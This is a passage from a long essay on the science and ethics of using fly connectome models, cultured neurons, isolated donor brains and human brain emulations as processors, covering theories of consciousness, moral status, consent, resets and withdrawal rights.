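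The software engineer Alex Wormuth built the Doom version. Gizmodo reports that each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and a program turns the resulting neural activity into moves. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells. In a real fly, dopamine cells in this group help the animal learn to avoid whatever came before a punishment.

It would be easy to conclude that a fly's brain can play Doom, but the set-up has three parts. Write s for the picture on the screen, E for the program that turns it into stimulation, B for the model of the fly's nervous system and D for the decoder that turns activity into moves. The move is then

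a = D(B(E(s))).

If E or D can learn, either might learn the game while B passes signals along. B can only rearrange the information about the screen that E supplies, and almost any large network with enough varied responses will produce output that a trained decoder can use. The same doubt applies to the cultured neurons that played Doom.

Three comparisons would help settle this. A developer could first remove the fly model and connect the encoder directly to the decoder. If the system played equally well, the model would be unnecessary. The developer could next shuffle the wiring, so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had random partners, and train a new decoder for the same length of time. If the real wiring did better than many shuffled versions, the fly's particular connections would be improving the system's play. To test for learning, the developer could freeze the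 decoder and compare a model whose dopamine cells respond to damage with one that receives the same number of dopamine signals at random times.

A connectome doesn't specify how synapses change, so stimulating dopamine cells in a model built from one has no lasting effect unless the developer adds a rule for how synapses respond. That rule would then be partly responsible for any improvement in the model.

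A fairer test of the wiring would use a behavior flies already have. Flies flee from dark shapes that quickly grow larger, because such a shape is usually something about to hit them. Doom's monsters throw fireballs, which also grow larger as they approach. If an untrained model with a simple, fixed decoder dodged fireballs, and models with shuffled wiring did not, that would be good evidence that the fly's own circuits produced the dodging.

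This is also why Eon Systems' simulated fly is a more meaningful experiment than the games, even though its brain model cannot learn and lacks the nerve cord. Its body resembles a fly's, so a success could come from the wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* says the developers of a virtual fly body with 67 parts and 102 ways of moving hope to control it with the real wiring of a fly's nerve cord. AI can already control that body, so they could compare the AI directly with the wiring.

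### A human brain as a general processor

A human brain may perform 10^15 operations per second, but nobody could simply load a program and use them, because those operations run the networks that one person's life has produced. A user could reach them only through the brain's inputs and outputs, and even the image-search system got at most ten bits per second out of the brain. A Rubin chip moves about 1.5 × 10^14 bits per second to and from its memory, and its owner can give it a different job within minutes.

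Better electrodes would carry more information to and from a biological brain, and an emulation would hardly need electrodes. In both cases, the user still wouldn't know which neurons to stimulate or what the responses mean. Either the brain or the decoder has to learn that. If the decoder does most of the learning, an ordinary neural network could probably do the whole job. If the brain does most of it, training will take time. The rats needed about a week and a half to improve from 55% to 62% at synchronising their activity. An emulation could train faster on faster hardware, but only if it had accurate update rules.

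Life support reduces the brain's energy advantage too. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the brain and its pumps, filters and temperature control would have to use less than about 450 watts in total to perform more operations per watt than Rubin does in 16-bit arithmetic. That may be achievable, but the comparison assumes that every operation in the brain contributes to the user's task. In all the experiments so far, only a tiny part of the brain's activity did.

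The body supplies more than oxygen and sugar. The brains in Guo and colleagues' experiments lasted longer with a liver, the rats worked because they were thirsty, and Bach-y-Rita's volunteers learned best when they could move the camera. A brain without a body would need substitutes that provide the right chemistry, a way to act on its surroundings and a reason to make an effort. For an emulation, these substitutes could be software, but somebody would still have to design them.

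Wakefulness is the hardest of these requirements to avoid. Bexorg can keep its brains under propofol because it only needs their chemistry. Someone who wanted to use a brain's ability to recognise, plan or reason would probably need the brain to be awake. The easiest way to use those abilities would then be to give it something like eyes, ears and a voice, and ask it for help. The user would be instructing someone who might refuse, rather than programming a processor.

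## When a system derived from a human brain has moral status

If surgeons could keep a person's brain awake outside the body, few people would doubt that it still mattered morally. It would have both a person's organisation and living human tissue. Emulations have only the organisation and cultured neurons have only the tissue, so their moral status is harder to judge.

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) discuss two properties that philosophers commonly link to moral status. Sentience is the capacity for conscious experience, such as feeling pain. Sapience is a set of higher abilities, including self-awareness and responding to reasons. On a common view, any sentient being has some moral status, and one that is also as sapient as a normal adult has full moral status. An accurate emulation of an adult would reason as well as the original, so the main dispute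 is whether it would be conscious.

### The argument for emulations

The case for giving an emulated person full moral status has three premises:

1. The way a human brain works, meaning how its parts affect one another, is enough for consciousness.
2. A running emulation works in the same way, at the level of detail that matters.
3. If two beings have the same abilities and the same experiences, a difference in material makes no difference to their moral status.

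If all three are true, an emulated person has the same moral status as the original. The argument applies to running emulations. A saved file has no experiences, though, like a patient under anaesthetic, it could have them again.

The premise about material is the least controversial. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare rejecting it to racism, since whether a being is made of silicon or carbon seems to matter no more in itself than skin colour does. They add the principle that being born or designed makes no difference to a being's moral status. For example, if a procedure caused a foetus to develop without a brain, the child's moral status would differ from a normal child's because it had no mind. The child would have the same status if the condition had arisen naturally.

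Some philosophers base moral status partly on belonging to a kind whose members are normally sentient or sapient, which would explain why newborn babies have full moral status. Someone could object that the relevant kind is the human species, which doesn't include software. But *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if there is some relevant difference between them. If an emulation has a person's memories, plans and pains, its lack of human cells is a weak reason to give it less consideration. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the principle about material doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious, so the other two premises have to establish that.

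### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known defence of the first premise is a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace a brain with silicon. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses it to argue that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences. Functional organisation is the way each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. A strict emulation would copy this organisation, whatever its parts were made of.

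In one thought experiment, a person with a headache is watching a basketball game between teams in bright red and yellow uniforms. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. They then replace the neighbouring neurons, and continue until none are left. The person behaves the same throughout, because each chip does the job of the neuron it replaced. If the final silicon brain has no experiences, they must have disappeared at some point during the replacement.

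If the experiences vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron could end a rich conscious life, and nothing else in nature seems to work like that. If they faded instead, then halfway through the replacement the person would see only a dull pink and feel only a twinge, while sincerely insisting that the uniforms were bright red and the headache was terrible. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that the experiences would not fade.

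The philosopher John Searle imagined a third outcome, in which the patient notices going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that this horrified thought would have to happen somewhere in the brain. But the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did, so nothing in the system could correspond to the new thought.

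A second version of the argument concerns the kind of experience a silicon copy would have. Suppose the copy saw blue where the original saw red. Surgeons could install a silicon duplicate of one brain circuit beside the original circuit, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience between red and blue, but the person would never notice. If Chalmers is right that this is absurd, an emulated headache would feel the same as a biological one and hurt as much.

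*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) collects several criticisms. The philosopher Ned Block argues that the thought experiment assumes what it is meant to prove. If consciousness depends on neurons, replacing them would change it, and the patient might not notice, since people sometimes miss large changes in what they see. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that chips could never do exactly what neurons do, so the patient's behaviour would change too. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with this, because the laws of nature might allow only neural tissue to have the right organisation.

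The thought experiment shows that anyone who denies consciousness to a perfect functional copy of a brain has to accept something strange about how people know their own minds. It doesn't prove that a silicon brain would be conscious. It is weaker evidence that an imperfect copy would be conscious, and the first human emulations will probably be very imperfect.

### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

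In his more famous objection, Searle disputes the premise that an emulation works as a brain does. A computer that simulates a storm stays dry, so a computer that simulates a brain may not have a mind. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add numbers, because calculation, unlike a storm, needs only the right sequence of steps.

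Seth accepts that simulating a computation can be the same as carrying it out. So the comparison with storms works only if consciousness is more like wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce, than like arithmetic, which it does. Critics of emulation therefore need a separate reason to think that consciousness depends on something a program lacks.

Neuroscientists leave physical details out of their models so that they can understand and run them. Chirimuuta argues that the usefulness of such a model doesn't show that the brain itself carries out a computation for which those details are irrelevant. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show which of the missing details matter for consciousness.

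### Consciousness and living cells

Seth proposes that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them are. On this view, a brain's main function is to keep a body alive. It constantly predicts signals from inside and outside the body and corrects its predictions or acts to make them come true. Emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well the body is doing. Even single cells need to stay alive, and they continually rebuild their own parts. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and it can stop running for a year without harm.

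Seth argues that this self-maintenance is hard to separate from the brain's signalling. Some spikes may protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so the same spike can both carry a signal and help keep the cell alive. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would need to detect it at an impractical number of places.

These examples count more heavily against replacing neurons with chips than against emulation, because software can simulate a spreading gas, however much computation that takes. Seth would answer that a program which calculates how a cell survives isn't itself surviving. This position is coherent, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on survival. Every known conscious being is alive, but each also has a nervous system with a complex organisation, so we can't tell from existing cases which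 of the two explains consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth doesn't insist that consciousness requires carbon, and he acknowledges that his whole case may be wrong.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a different reason to doubt that software could be conscious. It holds that consciousness depends on how much a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. On this view, a network in which signals only travel forwards has no consciousness, while one with the right kind of physical loops has some, whatever it is made of. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, therefore classes the theory as neither computational nor specifically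 biological.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied integrated information theory to pairs of very small systems built from on-off units. In each pair, one system was a simple computer programmed to reproduce everything the other did, yet according to the theory the two had different experiences. Each neuron in a brain is a physical object that acts on its neighbours, whereas an ordinary computer uses the same few circuits to calculate many simulated neurons in turn. Those circuits stay connected in the same way whatever program they run.

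Chalmers considers a similar arrangement and reaches the opposite conclusion. In his thought experiment, tiny people replace the neurons, then gradually take over each other's jobs until one person does all the work and keeps written records of every neuron's state. He argues that the system would still be conscious if the records preserved the original pattern of cause and effect. A processor that updates simulated neurons stored in memory is much like that single worker, so this step is crucial to the argument that emulations on ordinary chips could be conscious.

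If integrated information theory is right, the same emulation file could produce a conscious mind on a chip with brain-like physical connections but not on an NVIDIA processor. The theory's supporters would also have to accept that replacing a brain circuit with an equivalent computer could change someone's experience without that person being able to report it. This is hard to accept, and the theory remains very controversial, but its requirements for consciousness are more precise than those of most rival theories.

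The three views rank the possible systems very differently:

| View | Isolated human brain, awake | 200,000 cultured human neurons | Human emulation on ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers: the right organisation is enough | Conscious | Unlikely, because the culture has little of a brain's organisation | Conscious, if the copy is accurate enough |
| Seth: consciousness depends on life | Plausible | Unlikely now, but made of the right kind of material | Unlikely |
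| Integrated information theory: physical integration is what counts | Conscious | Possibly, to a small degree | Not in the way the person was |

On Chalmers's view, the emulation has a far stronger claim to moral status than the culture, while on the other two views living tissue has a stronger claim than software. A company that switched from cultured neurons to emulations to avoid ethical problems would therefore reduce the risk on those two views but greatly increase it on Chalmers's.

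### Whether a mind needs a body

In an MIT Technology Review article quoted in the blog post *Brain in a Vat*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that brains evolved to regulate bodies, and that thoughts and feelings are consequences of this regulation. On Barrett's view, a brain that grew in a vat would have no heart rate to adjust and no bodily sensations to interpret. Nothing would be good or bad for it, so it would have no mind. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World* (2012) defends the stronger view that consciousness requires a living body as well as events inside the skull.

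Barrett's argument is most convincing for a brain that has never had a body, such as an organoid, and doesn't apply easily to one removed from an adult. Barrett says that the brain keeps a model of its body in the world, and that this model is the mind. An adult brain built its model over decades and would still have it when it was removed. People who lose an arm often still feel it, which suggests that the model can outlast the body part it represents. Without any signals to correct it, the model might decay, but that would take time, and the period before then could be terrifying.

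Surgeons have come closest to creating such a case in hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects one half of the brain from the other. Scientific American's *Do you think a "brain in a vat* describes the possibility that the severed half remains an "island of awareness". It cannot speak or move anything, so nobody can ask it whether it is conscious. Because the severed half once had a body, evidence that it was unconscious would count against the idea that an established body model is enough for consciousness.

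Barrett requires only "something like a body", with systems to coordinate in a changing world, and it need not be biological. A simulated body might therefore be enough for an emulation. Seth agrees that a virtual body should be sufficient if computation is sufficient for consciousness. An emulation would also inherit the original brain's model of its body. Barrett's argument therefore supports giving an emulation a good virtual body, but it doesn't justify assuming that the emulation isn't conscious.

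### Two rules for uncertain cases

Asking the emulation would not settle whether it was conscious. All three views predict that if it copied a person's workings accurately, it would say it was conscious for the same reasons the person did. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. *AI and Consciousness* reports that Chalmers in 2023 gave about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI was already conscious. Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of six researchers interviewed in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says no theory is good enough to make any measurement of consciousness trustworthy.

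Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes judging virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In a 2013 talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg suggested assuming that any emulation could have the same mental processes as the original. A scientist who would give a real mouse a painkiller should give a virtual mouse a virtual one. The rule is simple and often cheap to follow, since a programmer can block a simulated pain signal without buying drugs.

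The rule could still miss some suffering, because a faulty emulation might be worse off than the original. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Sandberg cited in the talk, warned that the first conscious machines would probably have serious defects and might experience them. An emulated mouse with a badly tuned pain circuit could be in constant pain even if the original mouse was comfortable.

Jonathan Birch starts from the evidence about the system itself. His 2024 book, summarised in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025), replaces the question "Is it sentient?" with three categories. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to help people identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system is an investigation priority if the evidence falls short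 of that standard but more research could plausibly change that, and human activity may put the system at risk. The third category contains all other systems.

The precautions should be proportionate to the risk. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* quotes Birch's basic duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether deliberately or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is not gratuitous if it happens during a defensible activity despite proportionate efforts to prevent it. The duty therefore allows some research on sentience candidates, but people can reasonably disagree about what is proportionate. Birch favours using citizens' assemblies to decide this.

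Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, proposes a more specific test for brain organoids, starting from the consensus that a brain-dead human is not sentient. Current organoids also lack a working brainstem, the region at the base of the brain that controls wakefulness, so scepticism about their sentience is reasonable. But Birch sees early warning signs, and proposes treating an organoid as a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and responds to the organoid's needs.

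### Four systems under the two rules

Under Sandberg's rule, anyone running the 2024 fruit fly model should assume it could feel whatever a fly feels. That would be a reason not to stimulate its punishment-related dopamine cells thousands of times for a game of Doom. But the model is inactive until someone stimulates it, never learns and has nothing like a fly's changing levels of arousal. Sandberg's rule depends on what the developers copied, not how well they copied it, so it applies equally to crude and excellent models. On Birch's criteria, the present model is probably an investigation priority at most. A version with spontaneous activity, learning and a simulated body would have a much stronger claim to be a sentience candidate.

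Sandberg's rule doesn't apply to the culture of 200,000 neurons, because the culture doesn't emulate anything. If the rule were extended to treat the donor as the original, a dish of cells would count as a person, which is absurd. Birch's approach works better here. The culture has no brainstem and no known cycle of sleep and waking, and nothing shows that unpredictable stimulation is unpleasant for it, so it is probably not a candidate for sentience today. Its small size alone can't rule out sentience, since it has more neurons than a fly's brain, but its lack of organisation is better evidence against sentience. Companies that plan larger, more structured cultures should check for warning signs of sentience as they develop them.

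**The perfused dead brain.** This brain has the organisation that the culture lacks, so its status depends more on its condition than on its anatomy. A brain that reaches the machine hours after death, shows no organised activity and receives propofol is in much the same position as a brain-dead patient, and on present evidence it is not a candidate. If a team restored circulation to a human brain within minutes and saw waves like those in the isolated pig brains, it would be reasonable to treat that brain as a candidate immediately. Proportionate precautions would include continuous monitoring, anaesthetic and an agreed point at which to stop. Extending Sandberg's rule to such a brain would lead to similar precautions, since its original was a person.

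Both rules require serious protection for a full human emulation. Sandberg's rule gives the builder a reason to treat it as having the person's whole mental life, including plans and a wish to continue. Birch's duty, however, concerns suffering, so it doesn't settle whether someone may painlessly delete an emulation. It therefore sets only a minimum for what a builder would owe an emulated person.

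Bostrom and Yudkowsky also raise the possibility that an emulation could be sapient without being sentient. Philosophers have barely discussed whether such a being would have moral status, because every known person is presumably conscious. Even a builder who was sure that software cannot feel would need to answer that question before treating the emulation as mere equipment.

### Why processing density does not confer moral status

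By Carlsmith's central estimate, one Rubin chip performs as many 16-bit operations per second as four human brains. That is no reason to think it has the moral status of four people, or even one, because the chip might be forecasting the weather, with none of its calculations arranged as they are in a brain. On Chalmers's view, what counts is which states lead to which others, and operations per second, per litre or per watt don't measure that. Seth's view requires life, and integrated information theory requires a particular physical structure, neither of which a chip gains by running faster.

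Matching the brain's number of neurons is not enough to give a system moral status. CerebroSim simulates as many neurons as a human brain has, but their connections are not copied from any person's brain. An accurate emulation of a human brain would be a much stronger candidate, even if it took a minute to compute one second of thought.

Speed does affect how much experience fits into an hour, if there is any. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters morally, the length that counts is the one the subject lives through. At a thousand times human speed, one second on the clock would last 17 minutes for the emulation. In general, if n copies run at s times human speed for t hours, they live through

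H = n·s·t

hours between them. A thousand copies in pain at five times human speed would suffer for 5,000 hours in a single hour. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that they were conscious would still expect an average of 500 hours of suffering. Denser and cheaper chips increase n and s, so they raise the cost of being wrong about an emulation's moral status without changing what that status is.

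## The ethics of using a disembodied human brain as a processor

If a disembodied brain has moral status, people can wrong it, but that alone doesn't settle which uses of it would be wrong. The use discussed here is repurposing a brain, in which someone, for their own purposes, cuts a human brain, or an emulation of one, off from its own senses and actions and gives it other inputs and outputs.

Some similar arrangements fall outside the definition. In *The second-body problem*, dkl9 (2025) imagines a brain in a vat that stays in radio contact with its own body or steers a robot. That brain has new wiring, but it still perceives, acts and decides for itself. The volunteers who searched images at Columbia worked for someone else's purpose, but they used their own eyes and could leave. Bexorg's brains no longer receive sensory input, but the company studies their chemistry and gives them nothing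 to process. The definition covers brains whether or not they are awake, because repurposing might be acceptable in one state and not in the other.

### The case against

People who recoil from using a disembodied human brain as a processor may have different objections, and a safeguard that addresses one may not address the others.

The most obvious ethical problem is that the brain could suffer. An article in The Conversation, written after early reports of the BrainEx pig experiments, describes a conscious brain with no body as locked in with its own thoughts. It would be bored at best, and at worst it would go mad with no way to tell anyone, which the article calls a fate worse than death. Nobody knows whether this is right, and a brain used as a processor would at least receive some signals. But this use would also make suffering harder to notice, because the user would control the only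 outputs, and a decoder trained to pick out answers would treat distress as noise. Keeping the brain working could add to the suffering, because the user might have to create some want and control when to satisfy it, just as thirst was used to motivate Nicolelis's rats.

Engineers could in principle prevent the suffering with anaesthetic, a good virtual body or, in an emulation, a block on pain signals. That would not answer the objection that the user treats a person merely as a means, which Immanuel Kant held is always wrong. The word "merely" matters because people can use each other without doing wrong, as when customers use waiters to get food and waiters use customers to get tips. Philosophers have proposed many tests for telling wrongful use from ordinary use, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives counterexamples to nearly all of them.

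Repurposing a human brain as a processor clearly counts as use, because whoever does it wants only the brain's capacities. On the philosopher Samuel Kerstein's account, one person uses another by deliberately doing something to or with them, intending some aspect of them to contribute to the user's goal. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *How to Treat Persons*, a review of Kerstein's book, highlights the idea that we use people by using their capacities.

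Under Onora O'Neill's test, using a person is wrong if they are unable to consent, and they can consent only if refusing would stop the use. A mugger's victim can't consent, because the mugger will take the wallet either way. Using an isolated brain that has no output for refusing also fails the test. But so does resuscitating a collapsed jogger, which isn't wrong.

Pauline Kleingeld's more recent test focuses on the user instead. A person uses another merely as a means if they don't, as a matter of moral principle, make the use conditional on the other's genuine consent to being used in that particular way. This test works better for repurposing because one can check whether the user would stop if the brain refused, and whether they have built any way for it to communicate a refusal. The test has its own awkward case, a doctor who tries an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient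 because nothing else could save the patient's life. But the doctor is acting for the patient, as the passer-by acts for the jogger. Someone who repurposes a brain can't use that excuse, because they are acting for themselves.

Even genuine consent may not be enough. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a rich person offers to send a poor mother's children to excellent schools if she becomes a personal slave. She understands the terms and nobody threatens her, yet the rich person still seems to be treating her merely as a means. A dying patient who sold the use of their brain to support their family would be in much the same position.

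The mother's bargain is wrong partly because she can't leave. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza suggest in *Designing AI with Rights* (2020) that if designed servants have no realistic opportunity to exit their servitude, "slavery" may be the better word. Leaving is hard to arrange for a disembodied brain because, unlike an employee who still has a body after resigning, it would still need its pump, and an emulation would still need its costly chips. If the owner will switch off the machine when the work stops, the brain can only choose between working and dying. A real right to leave would therefore have to include upkeep afterwards, a way to communicate and something to do.

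A brain could lose control over its own mind even if it were comfortable, well paid and free to resign. To make it useful, the user has to teach it an unfamiliar code, which changes its synapses. The user also chooses everything it perceives and, if it is an emulation, can edit its stored values directly. An isolated brain has nothing against which to check what the user tells it. Teachers and advertisers also change minds, sometimes without consent, but pupils can look away, argue, or check what they hear against something else. The objection is much weaker if the person sets limits on what the user may change and people who don't work for the user can inspect the results.

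If nobody is conscious and nobody will be, the remaining objection is disrespect to the dead. Joseph Meaney argues a strict version of this in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Dignitas Cerebri*, published in July 2026. A Vatican charter for health workers rules out brain transplants because the brain is tied to a person's identity, and Meaney infers that nobody should keep a brain functioning outside the body either. He accepts that scientists may dissect a donated brain, so the wrong must lie in keeping it functioning. His argument relies on comparing such a brain to patients in deep comas, who are alive and entitled to care. But doctors have not declared those patients dead, and most of them still have some organised brain activity.

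A person who rejects that comparison can still think the living have duties to the dead, such as carrying out their wishes. Informed donation answers the objection on this view, but not on Meaney's, which is that no one can ethically agree to have their brain removed and partly revived.

### Agreeing in advance

People asked to consent to an unfamiliar condition can usually learn about it from someone who has experienced it. A patient facing an amputation, for example, can talk to amputees. Nobody has come back from being an isolated brain, so a consent form could describe the pump and the electrodes exactly but not what the experience would be like. Volunteers could try parts of it, perhaps through an hour of sensory isolation or a nerve block, but they would know throughout that they had a body to go back to.

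A company could try to get round this by running an emulation of the volunteer for an hour and asking it how it felt. But the copy would then have gone through the experience so that the original could decide whether to agree to it.

This ignorance doesn't make consent worthless, but it is a strong reason to let people withdraw it. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, lets a research subject end an experiment when continuing seems physically or mentally impossible. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for medical research, lets subjects withdraw at any time.

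People often make irrevocable decisions, such as donating a kidney, but letting someone repurpose one's awake brain is more like taking a job. The surgeon needs nothing more from the donor after the operation, whereas whoever repurposes the brain needs its effort every minute. English and American courts may order a person who breaks a promise to work to pay damages, but they won't order the person to do the work. A patient under general anaesthetic can't withdraw either, but that is acceptable because the patient feels nothing and will wake up able to complain.

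Copying a person adds a further difficulty. If someone agrees to let a company copy them and then goes home, the copy is left to do the work. The television series *Severance*, the subject of an essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, depicts a similar arrangement. Office workers have surgery that separates their consciousness at work from their consciousness at home. The self at home signs the contract, and the self at work does all the work.

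The idea that the original's agreement binds the copy has some merit, because the copy remembers agreeing and has the same values, and before the scan the person had some reason to expect to wake up as either. But after the split there are two people, and only one has to do the work. Someone who expects to go home may accept terms for a copy that they would not accept for themselves.

It is hard to say whether the copy is the person who made the promise, but somebody has to ask the copy either way. If it is a different person, it never agreed, and if it is the same person, it can change its mind like anyone else who has agreed to work.

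The same doubt can arise about a biological brain. The article in The Conversation describes animalism, the view that people are whole organisms and die when their bodies do. If animalism is true, a conscious brain kept alive by a pump would have the donor's memories but would not be the donor, so the donor's signed consent would have come from someone else. The article argues that the brain would still have full moral status.

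### A dead donor's brain

The easiest case to defend is a brain like Bexorg's, which comes from a dead donor and shows no organised activity. The best argument for allowing research on such brains begins with the medical benefit. A Biohaven drug that had failed in a mouse worked in these brains at an unexpectedly low dose. The brain tests apparently saved a year of development, according to The Blaze's *Disembodied human brains kept 'alive' for drug testing by controversial American startup* (2026). The donors or their families have agreed to research, and nobody is there to suffer. Brendan Parent, a New York University bioethicist on Bexorg's board, says that the brains already have almost none of the coordinated firing that even minimal consciousness requires, so the propofol is a second barrier to consciousness.

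This is a good defence, but it has weak points. Meaney says six ethicists approved the company's protocols, but they sit on its advisory board, and their approval is no substitute for outside inspection.

Consent is a bigger problem. In IRB Advisor's *Bioengineered Organ Research on the Recently Deceased*, Parent describes the usual donor form in many places as "sort of an all-or-nothing checkbox". People who tick it may be authorising research as a backup use if their organs are unsuitable for transplant, and Parent wonders how many of them know this. OKDIARIO reports that donors gave Bexorg's brains specifically for research. But donors may take "research" to mean the study of slices under a microscope, not of a whole organ that takes up oxygen on a machine for a day. Bexorg is also developing NeuroLens, which Lledo describes as a "virtual brain" trained on donors' medical records, physiological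 readings and tissue data. NeuroLens is a machine-learning model, not an emulation, but some donors would still want to know about it.

Better consent forms would solve much of this. SevenPonds' *Whole Body Organ Donation Raises Ethical Considerations* summarises guidelines that bioethicists have proposed for research on dead people whose bodies a machine maintains. The guidelines call for full disclosure to whoever makes the decision, and for a check that neither the dead person nor the family would object. A form for brain donors could name the machine, state the longest time a brain may spend on it, and let donors refuse this use while still donating tissue.

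Permission to test drugs on such a brain does not cover using it as a processor. The brain could not process information in this state, so anyone who wanted to use it that way would have to let its activity return.

Transplant surgeons already argue about a milder version of the case in which the activity does return. After a donor's heart has stopped and doctors have declared death, some teams restart the circulation inside the body to keep the organs healthy. Under the dead donor rule, a donor must be dead before surgeons remove any organs, and the removal must not kill them. According to *The Evolving Role of Extracorporeal In Situ Perfusion Technology*, critics argue that restoring the circulation undoes the declaration of death, because doctors made it on the grounds that the circulation had stopped.

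The most sensitive issue in normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) is whether blood might reach the brain again. Surgeons try to block this flow, whereas BrainEx deliberately perfuses the brain. In *Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) use in controlled donation*, a European panel was confident that NRP respects the dead donor rule if the safeguards work. The panel concedes that its confidence probably reflects bias, since the organisers chose members for their experience with the method.

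Bexorg can argue that the brains it now receives arrive too late to recover. But the company plans two-week runs to show how brains adapt to treatment. Brains adapt partly through their own activity, so researchers may be tempted to use less anaesthetic.

If organised activity returned to the brain, the researchers might have a patient with no body. Using that brain as a processor would be indefensible, because the donor agreed only to research on a dead organ, and that consent would not cover whoever might now be conscious. The least bad response would be to deepen the anaesthetic at once and then stop the pump, under a plan the donor had approved in advance. Some people would call that killing, but continuing could keep someone awake in a terrible state, with no way to ask them about it.

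In 2019 no committee existed to make such decisions. Stephen Latham, a Yale bioethicist and co-author of the pig study, said then that the work had no institutional oversight. It was not animal research, because the animals were already dead, and no ethics committee was set up to consider what would follow if consciousness returned. Universities have filled a similar gap in research on brain-dead people. The Alicia Patterson Foundation describes one such study at the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas, in which researchers needed the families' consent and had only 24 hours to work. The University of Pittsburgh created a committee for research on the dead after surgeons there proposed transplanting animal organs into brain-dead people. A similar committee for isolated brains would need the power to inspect the machines and recordings, and to stop an experiment.

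### Awake volunteers, resets and pieces of brain

Now suppose that the brain belongs to a volunteer who wants to be awake, and that a future surgeon can disconnect and reconnect the volunteer's nerves at will. During a shift, the volunteer perceives only a customer's signals, but can end the shift and get their body back with a deliberate thought. If the stop signal is reliable, the pay is fair and the work does no lasting harm, the job is very strange but not obviously wrong. The case of the poor mother is still a warning against recruiting desperate people.

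If the volunteer can't stop, the most important question is how long they would have to endure a mistake. Saturation divers, who live at high pressure for weeks, need days of decompression before they can leave their chamber, and few people would say they are enslaved. But while they wait, they can refuse to dive and complain over the intercom. A volunteer who can do neither might reasonably agree to ten minutes, but nobody should hold them to an agreement for a year. Any limit should be measured in the time the volunteer experiences, because ten minutes would last almost 17 hours for an emulation running at a hundred times human speed.

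An owner could keep an emulation's experience short by restoring its saved state after every hour of work. Over a year, the owner would get 8,760 hours of work from someone who always believes it is the first hour.

The owner might ask the emulation for consent at the start of each run, but the answer is almost certain to be the same each time, because the emulation hears the same question in the same state. Unlike a human who agrees to a second shift, it doesn't remember what the first was like. If it decides after fifty minutes that the work is unbearable, the reset erases that refusal.

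Whether a reset also kills someone is less clear. According to *Can software suffer?* (2014), Sandberg asks what happens if someone "kills" one version of an emulation and leaves others running. People sometimes lose an hour's memories to a sedative and don't think of it as death, but pain during that hour still matters even if nobody remembers it.

The owner could make consent meaningful by keeping a record of every run, telling each new run how many came before it and what they thought of the work, and treating a refusal by one as binding in all later runs. An owner who would not do this has not made the use conditional on consent, so the arrangement fails Kleingeld's test.

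Using only part of a brain raises different questions. If a laboratory kept a dead donor's visual cortex alive and trained it to sort pictures, the tissue on its own would have no plans and no wish to stop working, so it is hard to see how it could be a slave, though it might still feel something. In Science News' *Living brain tissue experiments raise new kinds of ethical questions*, the neuroethicist Karen Rommelfanger calls the problem one of "incrementalism", since nobody knows how much brain is too much. In her view, researchers would have crossed the line if they could measure some independent awareness in the tissue, and they should consider the ethics well before that point.

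That line is hard to apply, because no measurement of consciousness is trustworthy yet. Still, using an isolated visual cortex is much easier to justify than using a whole brain that is awake, provided the donor specifically consented and the tissue is monitored for organised activity. It would not be acceptable to produce such tissue by removing parts of a conscious person's brain until the person could no longer object, because that would kill the person, whatever the status of the remaining tissue.

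### Brains made to enjoy the work

Suppose a designer creates a brain that loves its work. *Designing People to Serve* (Petersen, 2011) defends making willing servants, while accepting that they could be people with full moral status. Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can build a person to almost any specification, from metal or human-like DNA. Making an ordinary person this way seems no worse than in vitro fertilisation. Making one who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics seems no worse either, since parents work hard to raise children with those traits.

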